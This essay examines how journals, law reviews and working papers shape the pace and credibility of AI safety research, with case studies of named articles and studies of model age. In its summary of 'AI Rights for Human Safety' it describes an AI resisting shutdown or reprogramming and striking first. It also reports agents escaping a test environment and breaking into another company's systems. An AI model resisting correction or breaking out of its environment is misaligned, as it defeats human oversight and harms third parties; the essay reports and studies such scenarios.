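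A philosopher who has never trained a model can check Thornley's proofs or object to D'Alessandro's account of deontology, so journal editors can find referees for these papers among people they already know. The arguments also go out of date slowly. Thornley mentions several chatbots from 2023, but his theorems don't depend on them.

### How a special issue changes the odds

By June 20, 2023, CAIS was advertising a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, with submissions due on November 1. The guest editors were Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the machine-learning researcher who founded CAIS.

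A philosopher who submits a paper on AI safety to an ordinary journal cannot be sure that the editor will regard it as philosophy. A call for papers on the subject removes that doubt and sets a deadline. CAIS announced the deadline more than four months ahead, and by then several fellows had already posted drafts for comment in the *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. Guest editors who know the field can also tell a new argument from one that safety researchers settled years ago, and they should find referees faster because they know whom to ask.

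The name of the journal helps most when the author comes up for a job or promotion. Gordon (2025), in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, calls *Philosophical Studies* "one of the leading journals in general philosophy", though he was advertising an issue that he co-edits. Articles in a special issue have volume and page numbers like any others, and a CV need not mention the guest editors. The University of Hong Kong's repository lists the journal's impact factor and ranking in its records of the articles by Sharadin and by Goldstein and Robinson, so an administrator can see them without opening either article. Authors can benefit even before publication by posting a version marked as forthcoming in the journal, as D'Alessandro did.

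How much a special issue shortens the wait for acceptance depends on its acceptance rate. At the rates that authors report for *Philosophical Studies*, a paper submitted to one similar journal after another waits 20.5 months on average. If a philosopher first tries a special issue that takes the usual 4.2 months to decide and accepts her paper with probability *q*, her average wait becomes 4.2 + (1 − *q*) × 20.5 months. A 50% chance would shorten it to about 14.5 months, and an 80% chance to about 8.3. Nobody outside the journal can calculate *q* for the AI safety issue without the number of submissions. The fellows may also have had better odds than most authors at any journal, since CAIS had selected them for their research ability.

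### From first draft to printed issue

The table covers five articles from the special issue and three that fellows published elsewhere during the fellowship or just after it. The draft dates and the last three articles' online dates come from the Center for AI Safety's news log for the fellowship. Those online dates may differ by some days from the journals' own. A dash marks a missing date.

| Article | First public draft | Accepted | Online | Issue | Draft to online |
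|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley, *The shutdown problem* | Oct 24, 2023 | Apr 8, 2024 | Jun 19, 2024 | 2025 | 7.9 months |
| Gallow, *Instrumental divergence* | Jun 14, 2023 | – | Apr 6, 2024 | 2025 | 9.8 months |
| Goldstein and Robinson, *Shutdown-seeking AI* | May 31, 2023 | – | Jun 6, 2024 | 2025 | 12.2 months |
| D'Alessandro, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* | May 27, 2023 | May 25, 2024 | Jun 13, 2024 | 2025 | 12.6 months |
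| Sharadin, *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* | – | – | Oct 21, 2024 | 2025 | – |
| Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski and Long, *AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants* (*AI & Society*) | – | – | Jun 30, 2023 | – | – |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (*AI & Society*) | – | – | Aug 2, 2023 | – | – |
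| Sharadin, *Predicting and Preferring* (*Inquiry*) | – | – | Aug 9, 2023 | – | – |

For the four articles with both dates, the median time from first public draft to online publication was 11 months, with a range of 7.9 to 12.6 months. Thornley's article was accepted 5.5 months after its draft, and D'Alessandro's almost exactly a year after.

D'Alessandro posted his draft five months before the call closed, so much of his year was not spent waiting for referees. Thornley posted his eight days before. The journal accepted Thornley's article 5.2 months after the deadline and D'Alessandro's after 6.8. Those times include any revisions, whereas the 4.2 months that authors report for the journal covers only the time to a first decision. The special issue therefore seems to have been somewhat quicker than the normal process. Its larger advantage was probably that neither author had to start again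 at another journal.

These are also only the papers that were accepted. At the journal's usual rates, about half of all papers would be accepted for publication in roughly the same time. Four acceptances within that time don't show how long the fellows' other papers took, or how many the guest editors rejected.

The eight articles appeared online a median of about 16 months after the fellowship began on January 9, 2023, with a range of 5.7 to 21.4 months, although some of the work may have begun earlier. The articles in *AI & Society* and *Inquiry* took 5.7 to 7 months, and those in the special issue took 15 to 21. Harding also had an article in BJPS on how to tell what a language model represents internally. CAIS logged it on October 7, nine months after the fellowship began.

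Both articles in *AI & Society*, an interdisciplinary journal, concern the abilities of then-current language models, a subject on which a year's delay would make an article less useful. The articles that waited for *Philosophical Studies* are mostly about rational choice and moral theory. With so few papers this could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if authors chose the journal that counts for more in their department unless their argument would soon be out of date, and then chose a faster one.

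The printed issue came much later. Its opening article, *What is AI safety?* by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, is dated June 24, 2025, a year after Thornley's article appeared online. The delay should have done little harm to the earlier authors, since committees mostly don't wait for print, but it meant a longer wait for the introduction that sets out the field's boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, and find it in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

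### Guest editors from the same programme

The obvious weakness of the arrangement was that the guest editors were close to many of the authors. Kirk-Giannini was a fellow himself, and Hendrycks ran CAIS, which hosted the other fellows. Both had discussed Gallow's paper with him. The Digitale Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library's catalogue, lists 22 articles for the issue. Eight have a fellow as first author, and Kirk-Giannini co-wrote one of those eight. CAIS also had an interest in filling the special issue, because it counted the issue among its fellowship's achievements.

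Favouritism can be unintentional. An editor who has spent months discussing a paper over lunch knows its best version and may miss gaps that a stranger would notice. Anonymous review offers less protection here than usual, because the drafts were on public forums under their authors' names. A promotion committee member who learned of these connections could reasonably give the articles less weight, which would be unfair to an author whose paper had passed a demanding review.

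Journals can guard against such conflicts by having a regular editor choose the referees and make the decision whenever an author is a guest editor or a close colleague of one, and by disclosing this in print. The list of contents doesn't show whether *Philosophical Studies* did this. The call was at least open to everyone, and fourteen of the articles have first authors from outside the fellowship.

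The editors do not seem to have favoured papers that agreed with CAIS or its funder. Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, yet Gallow and Sharadin both attack one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe. David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis", in the same issue, disputes the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly become superintelligent. Fellows also published in journals where CAIS had no guest editors. The best example is Harding's article in BJPS, where even the editors don't see authors' names.

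None of this rules out favouritism towards individual papers. A convincing test would compare the acceptance rates of fellows and outsiders, and use referees with no connection to CAIS to grade both sets of papers.

A special issue also helps only people who are ready when it opens. A philosopher who heard about the call in June 2023 and had no draft was competing with fellows who had been paid since January to work almost entirely on the subject. Anyone who became interested in 2024 had missed it. *Philosophical Studies* has since offered another opening with an issue on superintelligent robots, which Gordon edits with David Gunkel. Its extended deadline was October 31, 2025.

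### Drafts without a journal, and where the fellows went

CAIS recorded nine drafts by fellows between February and October 2023. Four became articles in the special issue. The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong lists a fifth, a survey of deception by AI systems by Goldstein, Peter Park and others, among its 2024 publications.

The other four are harder to trace. *The Polarity Problem*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, is about conflict and cooperation between future AI systems. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), Barrington argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Neither paper seems to have appeared in a journal. Thornley's *There are No Coherence Theorems* and Goldstein's *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* are not in the special issue under those titles. Gallow and D'Alessandro renamed their papers,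 so some of these four may also have been published under other titles.

An unpublished draft affects some fellows more than others. Goldstein had several other articles from the same year and already held a senior post. *Absolutist AI* is the only paper listed on the Center for AI Safety's page for Barrington, a graduate student. Anyone can read and cite it, and AI safety researchers may value it as highly as a journal article, but a philosophy hiring committee would probably treat it as a writing sample rather than a publication.

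Several fellows have held university posts since the funding ended, and some have kept working on AI safety and with each other. By June 2024, D'Alessandro had moved from Munich to the University of Oxford, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In May 2025, Kirk-Giannini was still at Rutgers–Newark and Harding was at Stanford. Goldstein had joined the University of Hong Kong by December 2025. That month, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) published *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI. The AI & Humanity Lab lists later work by Sharadin, including a paper with Harding on what it means for a machine-learning model to have a capability.

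It is harder to say whether the fellowship advanced their careers. Goldstein was already an associate professor, and he may have had to move anyway because the Dianoia Institute has closed. The best evidence would be a study comparing the fellows with applicants whom CAIS interviewed and rejected, but none seems to exist. Affiliations printed on journal articles also give too favorable a picture, because they would leave out any fellow who left for an AI company or stopped writing for journals.

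## Law: student-edited reviews and a new field of AI safety scholarship

Law professors in the United States also build their careers on journal articles, but students edit the journals that matter most, known as law reviews. An author can submit an article to dozens of law reviews at once and often receives an offer within a month. Comparing American law with philosophy therefore helps show how much of the delay in philosophy comes from journals themselves, and how much from exclusive submission and the search for referees.

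### Hiring and tenure at American law schools

Few people get a first tenure-track job in law each year. The law professor Sarah Lawsky counted 105 reported hires at 75 schools, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026). Hires averaged 76 a year from 2014 to 2021 and 122 from 2022 to 2025. In many years, graduates of six law schools (Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, NYU and Columbia) take as many as half of the jobs, according to Leiter Reports' *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026).

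Candidates often spend a year or two in a fellowship first, mainly to write. A school that likes an application invites the candidate to present her main article, usually called the job talk paper, to the faculty. Much of the audience works in other areas of law, such as tax or criminal procedure, so she has to persuade them that her problem matters before she defends her answer. The article also shows them what she will write about and which courses she could teach.

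That made AI an awkward subject until recently. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025) that when he was looking for a job, nobody could apply as a scholar of law and AI. An applicant had to be, for example, a civil procedure scholar who happened to have a paper on machine learning and class actions.

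For tenure, law schools mostly expect several substantial articles, and they count those published in law reviews, although few law reviews use outside referees. An assistant professor who writes about AI safety therefore needs a good law review to accept her article, but she doesn't need a specialist journal or a new tenure rule.

### How an article gets an offer

Most law reviews open to submissions around February 1 or August 1. The author uploads her article, often with a CV and a cover letter, and chooses where to send it. Student editors read submissions as they arrive and pass the promising ones to colleagues. Salib believes that all members of the *Harvard Law Review*, perhaps 60 people, meet and vote on the finalists.

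An offer comes with a deadline, sometimes as short as 48 hours. The author can then ask law reviews where she would rather publish to decide before that deadline, a request known as an expedite. If one of them makes an offer, she can use it to make the same request of journals ranked higher still. When she accepts an offer, she withdraws the article from all the other journals.

Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026) gives figures for 2025 from the 747 law reviews that use the company's submission software. Acceptances took 19 days on average. About 80% of offers came within 25 days and more than 90% within 40. Rejections took 47 days on average, probably because many boards wait until they have filled their last slot and then reject the remaining submissions together. Editors rejected 14 articles for each one they accepted.

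If authors had to submit to one law review at a time, with one acceptance in 15 decisions, an article would collect 14 rejections on average before its first offer. At 47 days per rejection and 19 for the acceptance, that would take 14 × 47 + 19 = 677 days, or about 22 months, close to the 20.5 months calculated earlier for a philosophy paper. The true figure would be lower, since law reviews reject so many articles partly because each author submits to so many reviews. Still, the comparison suggests that multiple submission saves far more time than fast reading does.

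*Can Law Review Submissions Be Improved?*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that unlimited expedites overwhelm student editors. It proposes that authors with an offer should either accept it or name at most three journals they would prefer. The post defends the ranking of law reviews because nobody can read everything and a good placement is some evidence of quality. It also defends expedites in principle, because interest from one journal helps editors elsewhere find good articles among a very large number of submissions.

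Authors can still lose time if they finish in the wrong month. An article completed in early October may have to wait until February, when most law reviews have a new volume to fill. In *My Experiences with the August 2022 Law Review Submission Window*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2022) writes that he usually avoids submitting in August, but that he had two time-sensitive pieces that could not wait for February, including one that responded to court opinions from that May.

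### Why printing takes longer

After the offer, students have to check every footnote. They look up the source, confirm that the cited page supports the sentence, and put the citation in the required format. Scholastica reports a median submission length of 21,656 words, more than twice the length of many philosophy articles, and Salib mentions articles with 300 footnotes. The students do this work alongside their classes, much of it in the summer.

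The academic calendar adds to the wait. Each volume has a fixed number of issues, and a new board of students takes over every spring. By mid-April, many of the better-known law reviews have filled the volume they will print over the following academic year, so an article accepted in March may come out that autumn or more than a year later. In *Coming Soon*, Megan Schutzen, senior articles editor of the *University of Miami Law Review*, promises authors on a special track a decision within seven days, starting in August 2026, but the issue is due in spring 2027.

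In Europe, legal academics work under more varied rules. Leading British journals such as the *Modern Law Review* use academic referees and expect exclusive submission, so authors there go through much the same process as philosophers. In Germany, candidates for a professorship have traditionally written a second book-length thesis after the doctorate, and scholars also write commentaries that explain a statute article by article. In AI safety, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, and the University of Cambridge have launched a commentary on the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. They add each chapter when it is ready, which suits a law that regulators are still learning to apply.

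### Building a field inside the existing rules

In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at CAIS, around the time its philosophy fellowship ended. Salib, who was advising CAIS, helped organise the meeting. There he met Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Kevin Frazier, with whom he now runs the Center for Law and AI Risk (CLAIR).

The group's research agenda appeared on the legal website Lawfare the following March. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) begins with ten general questions and lists 54 more under 11 headings, most of which are established fields of law. One question under constitutional law is whether the government would owe compensation for shutting down a dangerous model in an emergency. Another, under antitrust, is whether competing companies may agree to pause development. A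 specialist in either field could take up such a question without first becoming an AI scholar, and a job candidate could present the result as constitutional or antitrust law.

Around the end of 2023, Arbel, Salib and Frazier also sought money for a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review. They planned a call for papers and a conference for the chosen authors, and needed funds for flights and hotels. In their request on Manifund, a site where selected donors recommend grants, they wrote that success would bring AI safety "a lot of credibility and prestige" among legal academics. Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, recommended the grant, but Manifund could not pay it because other year-end grants had used up the money.

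CLAIR was new when the agenda came out, and offered scholars a place to discuss drafts. Salib said in 2025 that talking to this small community had been very useful to him when he changed subjects, but that the field still had little formal infrastructure. LawAI, which provides some of that infrastructure, grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and received 9.5 times as many applications for its seasonal research fellowship as in 2024.

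The most direct attempt to produce AI safety professors is at Alabama, where Arbel leads an initiative on AI. The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Risk Governance Fellow* advertises a one-year post, renewable once, preferably starting in the 2026–27 academic year. The post aims to prepare the fellow for the entry-level tenure-track market and to help define a new field of legal scholarship. Applicants need a law degree or an equivalent such as a related doctorate, and must send a writing sample and explain their interest in AI safety. The post can't lead to tenure, so its value depends on whether other law schools hire the fellow afterwards. Training one fellow at a time will not change the profession quickly, since there are only about a hundred openings a year across all of law, but a fellow who becomes a professor can teach and publish on AI safety for decades.

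### Two articles from draft to print

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, above all when the agents work for a government. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues instead that giving some AI systems rights would make conflict with humans less likely. On this account, a company would normally shut down or reprogram a highly capable system whose goals differ from its own. The system would expect this and resist, so each side would have a reason to strike first. Threatening the system with punishment would add little, because it already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed. If it could make contracts, own property and sue, it would gain more from continued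 trade than from conflict, and would have something to lose by attacking.

| | *Law-Following AI* | *AI Rights for Human Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier public version | Alignment Forum posts, compiled August 5, 2022 | Talk at CAIS, about 2023 |
| Full draft | Dated May 2, 2025 | Posted by August 2, 2024 |
| Accepted | By May 13, 2025 | By June 28, 2025 |
| Printed | October 2025, *Fordham Law Review* | June 2026, *Virginia Law Review* |
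| Draft to print | About 5 months | About 22 months |

The last row exaggerates the difference between the two journals. O'Keefe and his co-authors already had an offer when they announced their draft. *Law-Following AI*, a post in O'Keefe's newsletter, Jural Networks, described the draft as forthcoming that autumn. Salib and Goldstein shared theirs in the summer they began writing it, and spent part of the 22 months presenting it. Counted from the date by which each article had certainly been accepted, one took at least 5 months to be printed and the other at least 11.

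Both articles reached readers before their journal issues came out. Goldstein posted the draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* on LessWrong on August 2, 2024, and another user linked to it on the EA Forum the next day. Salib presented it at Fordham's law school that autumn and in Toronto in October 2025. A short version of *Law-Following AI* appeared on Lawfare within a day of the paper's announcement. Scholars were also debating the idea before the full article was in print. More than forty met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss it, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and in September *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critiqued its legal and technical foundations.

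Law professors also cite each other's drafts. The printed *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites two forthcoming articles to show how scholars were responding to AI, one by Noam Kolt that was due later in 2026 and one by Gabriel Weil that was due in 2027, and links to both manuscripts.

Judging by its abstract, *Law-Following AI* changed only slightly during the months of editing. The posted draft said that the proposal "may seem like a significant shift" in the legal view of the world, while the printed version concedes that it would be a significant change. The other edits mostly tightened sentences. The abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* changed more. The August 2024 draft said researchers agreed that some highly capable AI systems would "likely" have goals that humans don't want. The printed version says that such systems will have these goals "by default" and that existing law "will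 actively make things worse".

Late printing allowed Salib and Goldstein to update their evidence. Their article mentions an AI model released in February 2026, and they checked some web pages as late as April. *Law-Following AI* relies on test results from March 2025 and calls the agents of its day "brittle and unreliable". That description soon became outdated, but the argument concerns more capable agents that companies were still trying to build.

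Fast publication was useful for this article. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When LawAI co-hosted a public discussion of such failures the next month, its researchers could point to an article on unlawful acts by AI agents that had been published nine months earlier. A philosopher who first submitted a paper on the subject in February 2025 and faced the average wait of 20.5 months would have had it accepted in October 2026.

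### What student editors reward

Long articles suit a subject that most readers don't know. *Law-Following AI* is 73 pages long and the draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* is 88, while a machine-learning conference might allow eight or nine. That length leaves room to explain what an AI agent is, review the existing law, answer objections and propose reforms. But writing and checking that much takes months. Salib told AXRP that "to a first approximation, no one reads law review articles," though he added that people use them as reference works and that courts cite them regularly.

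A law review article also has to be about law. *Law-Following AI* discusses agents, legal duties and comparisons with corporations and governments in its first three parts and AI alignment research in its fourth, which seems a reasonable order for its audience. The requirement could discourage authors whose best idea is mainly technical, although a leading law review published *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which includes game theory tables. Salib considers such tables unusual even among economically minded lawyers.

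This scholarship usually concerns American law. *Law-Following AI* raises concerns about the US federal government replacing its staff with AI agents, and about the doctrines that protect American officials from lawsuits. By contrast, Hernandez Delgado's critique draws on Spanish law for an existing model of the status that the article proposes. Other countries will need their own answers on liability and official immunity, but an author who wants to publish in a prestigious American law review has less reason to provide them.

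Students who are not specialists may also find it easier to see that an article is new than that it is right. *AI Rights for Human Safety* is described in its abstract as the first systematic study of how law affects the risk of catastrophic conflict between humans and AI, and its introduction describes its model as the first of its kind, to the best of the authors' knowledge. Both claims may well be true, and they are what a busy editor needs to know. Advice to authors on this point is confusing. A law blogger at smithblawg understood from a *Yale Law Journal* webinar that authors should avoid too much literature review but work hard at situating the article.

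Students may also look for other signs of quality, such as the author's CV. Some law reviews guard against this. For example, Ellie Park told authors to anonymise their manuscripts when announcing that the *Cornell Law Review* would open for submissions in February 2026.

These articles do get expert criticism, mostly from people the authors already know. *Law-Following AI* thanks 19 people for comments, including six of the eight people who wrote the Lawfare agenda and several well-known AI safety researchers. That is far more expert readers than the two or three a philosophy journal would find, but the authors chose them, and none of them could stop publication. Footnote checks catch sources that don't support a claim, but they are poor at catching a source that is itself mistaken or a model with unrealistic assumptions.

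Salib is "weakly in favor" of law reviews, though he admits to some bias. By his account, Goldstein shares Symons' worry about narrow niches in philosophy and adds that an unfashionable idea can fail because every available referee already disagrees with it. Dozens of clever students with no position to defend may be more willing to take a chance on it. But a philosophy department that counts only peer-reviewed work could give Goldstein little credit for an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, even though it reaches a wider audience.

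### Time lost before the writing starts

Salib had the idea for *AI Rights for Human Safety* around the time he was looking for an academic job, or soon afterwards. He gave a talk about it at CAIS and then, in his words, "kind of sat on it". Other law professors found catastrophic risk from AI far-fetched. When he presented an earlier paper, on whether AI systems would want to improve themselves, he spent most of his time trying to persuade law faculties that AI systems might soon have goals and plan how to achieve them.

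He says he returned to the idea because AI had become more capable and he had "mostly completed" what he considered a fairly normal set of articles for tenure. By March 2024, his work had appeared in the law reviews of the University of Chicago, Northwestern and Texas, so his case for tenure rested largely on work other than the Virginia article. Even then, he expected that either no law review would accept that article or a random one would. In autumn 2024, the faculty at Fordham surprised him by accepting the premise and going straight to the details of the model.

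This delay, probably a year or more, happened before he submitted the article to any journal, so a faster journal would not have helped him. This account is one person's recollection, and he can't say how much of the delay was due to tenure and how much to sceptical colleagues or to AI systems that were still unimpressive. But it fits the pattern Tripodi and colleagues found in other disciplines, where many academics take up new topics after tenure.

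Law therefore weakens the claim that journals must slow AI safety research. A discipline can require journal articles and still give authors a decision in weeks if it allows multiple submission and does not use referees. Drafts can also circulate while authors wait for print. The drawback of this system is that an article can be accepted without review by an independent expert. Law gives more support to the worry that careers make people wait to start safety work. That wait may be getting shorter, now that a law school advertises for fellows in AI risk and the *Virginia Law Review* has printed an article that its author thought might be unpublishable.

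## Economics and political science: working papers first, journals years later

Economists usually wait far longer than law professors for a journal to accept a paper, but they usually read each other's papers before then. They post them as working papers, often in the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation to which many leading economists belong. Other economists present, cite and teach these papers while their authors are still revising them for a journal. A working paper can make an economist well known within months, but most of the credit towards tenure comes when a journal accepts it, and departments care a great deal about which journal.

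### The weight of five journals

In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) traced the careers of economists whom the top 35 American departments hired into tenure-track jobs between 1996 and 2010. They examined the effect of publishing in the "Top Five" journals: the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Econometrica*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *American Economic Review*. According to a summary of the same name by CEHD, the research centre that Heckman directs, economists with three Top Five articles received tenure at a rate 370% higher than economists who had published a similar amount but had no Top Five articles. The rate measures how quickly economists received tenure, so the figure does not mean that they were 370% more likely to get it eventually.

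Some of this difference probably reflects better work, which both referees and tenure committees would notice. But Heckman and Moktan consider the Top Five an unreliable filter, because a substantial share of influential articles appear elsewhere. They argue that relying on it rewards "careerism over creativity". A good paper on AI risk in an interdisciplinary journal may do little for an economist's prospects at a leading department.

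Acceptance at a top journal is slow as well as rare. Around 1970, leading economics journals typically accepted papers within six to nine months of submission. By 2000, review and revision took about two years on average, as Glenn Ellison showed in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002). David Card and Stefano DellaVigna later found that the Top Five's acceptance rate had fallen from 15% to 6% by 2012. A paper with a 6% chance at each of the five journals would have about a 27% chance of getting into at least one, and trying all five could use up much of a probationary period. Heckman and Moktan's own paper came out in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in June 2020, 19 months after they summarised it for the public on November 1, 2018.

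Economists have largely given up on hiding authors' names from referees, which makes it easier to circulate papers early. The American Economic Association's journals stopped in 2011 because referees could usually find the working paper by searching for its title. Philosophy journals such as BJPS still try to keep authors anonymous.

Political scientists share conference papers and preprints, but no series is as central to their discipline as the NBER working papers are to economics, and leading journals such as the *American Political Science Review* still use anonymous review. In political theory and comparative politics, many departments also expect a book from a university press, which can take longer than several articles. A political scientist who studies how governments could verify an agreement on AI can therefore get early readers for a draft, but fewer colleagues will treat it as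 part of the literature than would in economics.

### Two models of AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, presented his work on AI and existential risk in a public lecture on May 26, 2023 (summarised in Markus' Academy, 2023). He marked the September 12 conference draft, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), as preliminary and asked for comments. The NBER issued the working paper in November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in its December 2024 issue, about 18 months after the lecture and 13 months after the NBER paper. That is quick for economics, perhaps because the journal specialises in short papers and avoids long rounds of revision.

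Jones asks how long a society should use an AI technology that speeds up growth but could kill everyone. Suppose it raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income, using AI for *T* years and then stopping gives an expected wellbeing of

*e*^(−0.01*T*) × (*v* + 0.1*T*),

where *v* is the value of a year of life at today's income, as a multiple of what a person consumes in that year. This is highest when *T* = 100 − 10*v*. If *v* is 6, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time incomes will have risen about 55-fold and the risk of extinction will have reached 33%. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short popular summary, reports the same trade: a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a 50-fold rise in income.

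The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice under the same calculation is not to use AI at all. Jones also finds that people should be much more cautious if extra income matters less to the rich than logarithmic utility implies, and should accept more risk if AI would also help them live longer.

The wait for a journal did little to limit the influence of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*. An article in *Economics Letters* cited it in 2023, according to its citation record. On April 21, 2024, eight months before the journal issue, the EA Forum user TomHoulden (2024) posted *'The AI Dilemma'*, which summarised the paper for non-economists and extended it to the question of how long to pause AI development. He found an error in his code the following year and added a correction to the post. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce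 A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. That paper also first appeared as an NBER working paper.

The abstract of *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) became slightly more guarded between September 2023 and publication. In the earlier version, Jones wrote that many experts "note" that advances in AI entail existential risk, and he included human extinction among the possible outcomes. In the published version, he wrote that many experts "worry" about this, and that the outcome could be "even possibly human extinction". Referees may have asked for these changes, or Jones may have made them himself.

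Jones already held a named chair at Stanford, so the delay did little harm to his career. A junior economist with the same paper would have had to list it as a working paper for those 18 months, and would then have had a publication outside the Top Five, in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

*Racing to the precipice*, an older paper on AI risk, took about three years to get from report to journal issue. It came out in 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that has since closed, and *AI & Society* later published a six-page version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, a disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows and as they become more hostile to one another,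 especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For instance, a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

This argument also spread without the journal. Readers could find the report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, and Bostrom discussed the model in his widely read book *Superintelligence* (2014). The three worked at institutes that existed to study such risks, so they needed a journal article less than an economist on the tenure track would have.

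Neither model depends on the abilities of a particular AI system, so both have aged well, and three years made no difference to their mathematics. A reader in 2026 can replace the imaginary teams in the 2013 report with real companies and check whether the assumptions hold.

### When the experiment is older than the argument

Publication delays are a bigger problem for social scientists who run experiments on AI models. A study of whether a chatbot gives biased advice, or deceives the people it negotiates with, describes the models the researchers tested. By the time the study is published, most people may be using different ones.

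Three 2026 studies measured how old the models tested in earlier research were. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) collected 1,845 journal articles, preprints and other publications that evaluated language models, and used the newest model in each. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) did the same for thousands of medical papers, using the models named in titles and abstracts. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) used hand checks of 40 records chosen for variety.

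| Study | What it covers | Age of the newest tested model at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | 1,845 publications, 2023 to November 2026, mostly on health | Median of 504.5 days in journal articles and 218 in preprints |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical records that name a model, 2023 to June 2026 | Mean of about 4 months in early 2023 and 18 months in spring 2026 |
| Iacono | 40 records, July 2025 to July 2026 | Median of 395 days in journal articles and 56 in preprints |

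Gabashvili also reports that Kim and colleagues found a median of 14.2 months in a separate study of 5,343 medical papers, the same median as for the health papers in her collection. Of the 2026 publications for which she could identify a successor model, 97% came out after that successor's release.

Gabashvili found that most of the ageing of the models in published articles happened before the journal received the paper. In the 545 articles with usable dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the manuscript arrived, and the journal took a median of 137 days after that. Among articles published after a successor model was released, 81% were already out of date when the journal received them, so even instant peer review would not have made them current.

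Journals may still be responsible for some of this delay. The date of receipt is when the journal that finally published the article received it, so if two other journals had already spent five months each rejecting it, those ten months count as time before submission. Gabashvili lists earlier submissions among the possible causes, alongside slow adoption of new models, ethics approval and writing, but her dates can't separate them. In disciplines with exclusive submission and low acceptance rates, earlier rejections could account for a good part of the delay.

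Researchers also choose older models. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released three months earlier. Of the trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the time careful research takes. But only 22 trials tested a current family, and a slow trial is more likely to have its model family discontinued before it is published. A team that chose a popular model in 2023 and published in 2026 may have made a good choice at the start.

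*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) provides better evidence that researchers' choice of model matters. It covers 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and compares the models they tested with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best on a capability index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Most papers don't give the test dates, however, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers seem to test weaker models than they could, but probably by less than the 10.45-point gap suggests.

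Such gaps matter most when authors generalise from the models they tested to AI as a whole, as Gringras and Salahshoor estimate 52.5% of abstracts do. A committee or regulator who reads that "AI" fails at a task may not realise that the result concerns a cheap model from two years earlier.

None of these studies reports separate figures for economics or political science, and two of them cover mostly health research. A survey experiment doesn't need a hospital's approval and may take less time to run than a clinical trial, but peer review may then take longer. The 17-month median for journal articles is therefore only a rough guide for social scientists.

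Iacono suggests that rankings, pass rates and statements about what AI can't do may change with the next model release, while findings about trust, learning or how an organisation works usually last longer. By this reasoning, a finding about how often a model lies to a negotiating partner would date quickly, but one about how people react when they find out might not. Authors could rerun their main test on a newer model before publication, but there is clear evidence of this in only three of Iacono's 40 records. Later researchers can't always repeat the original test either, because companies withdraw old models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines this problem.

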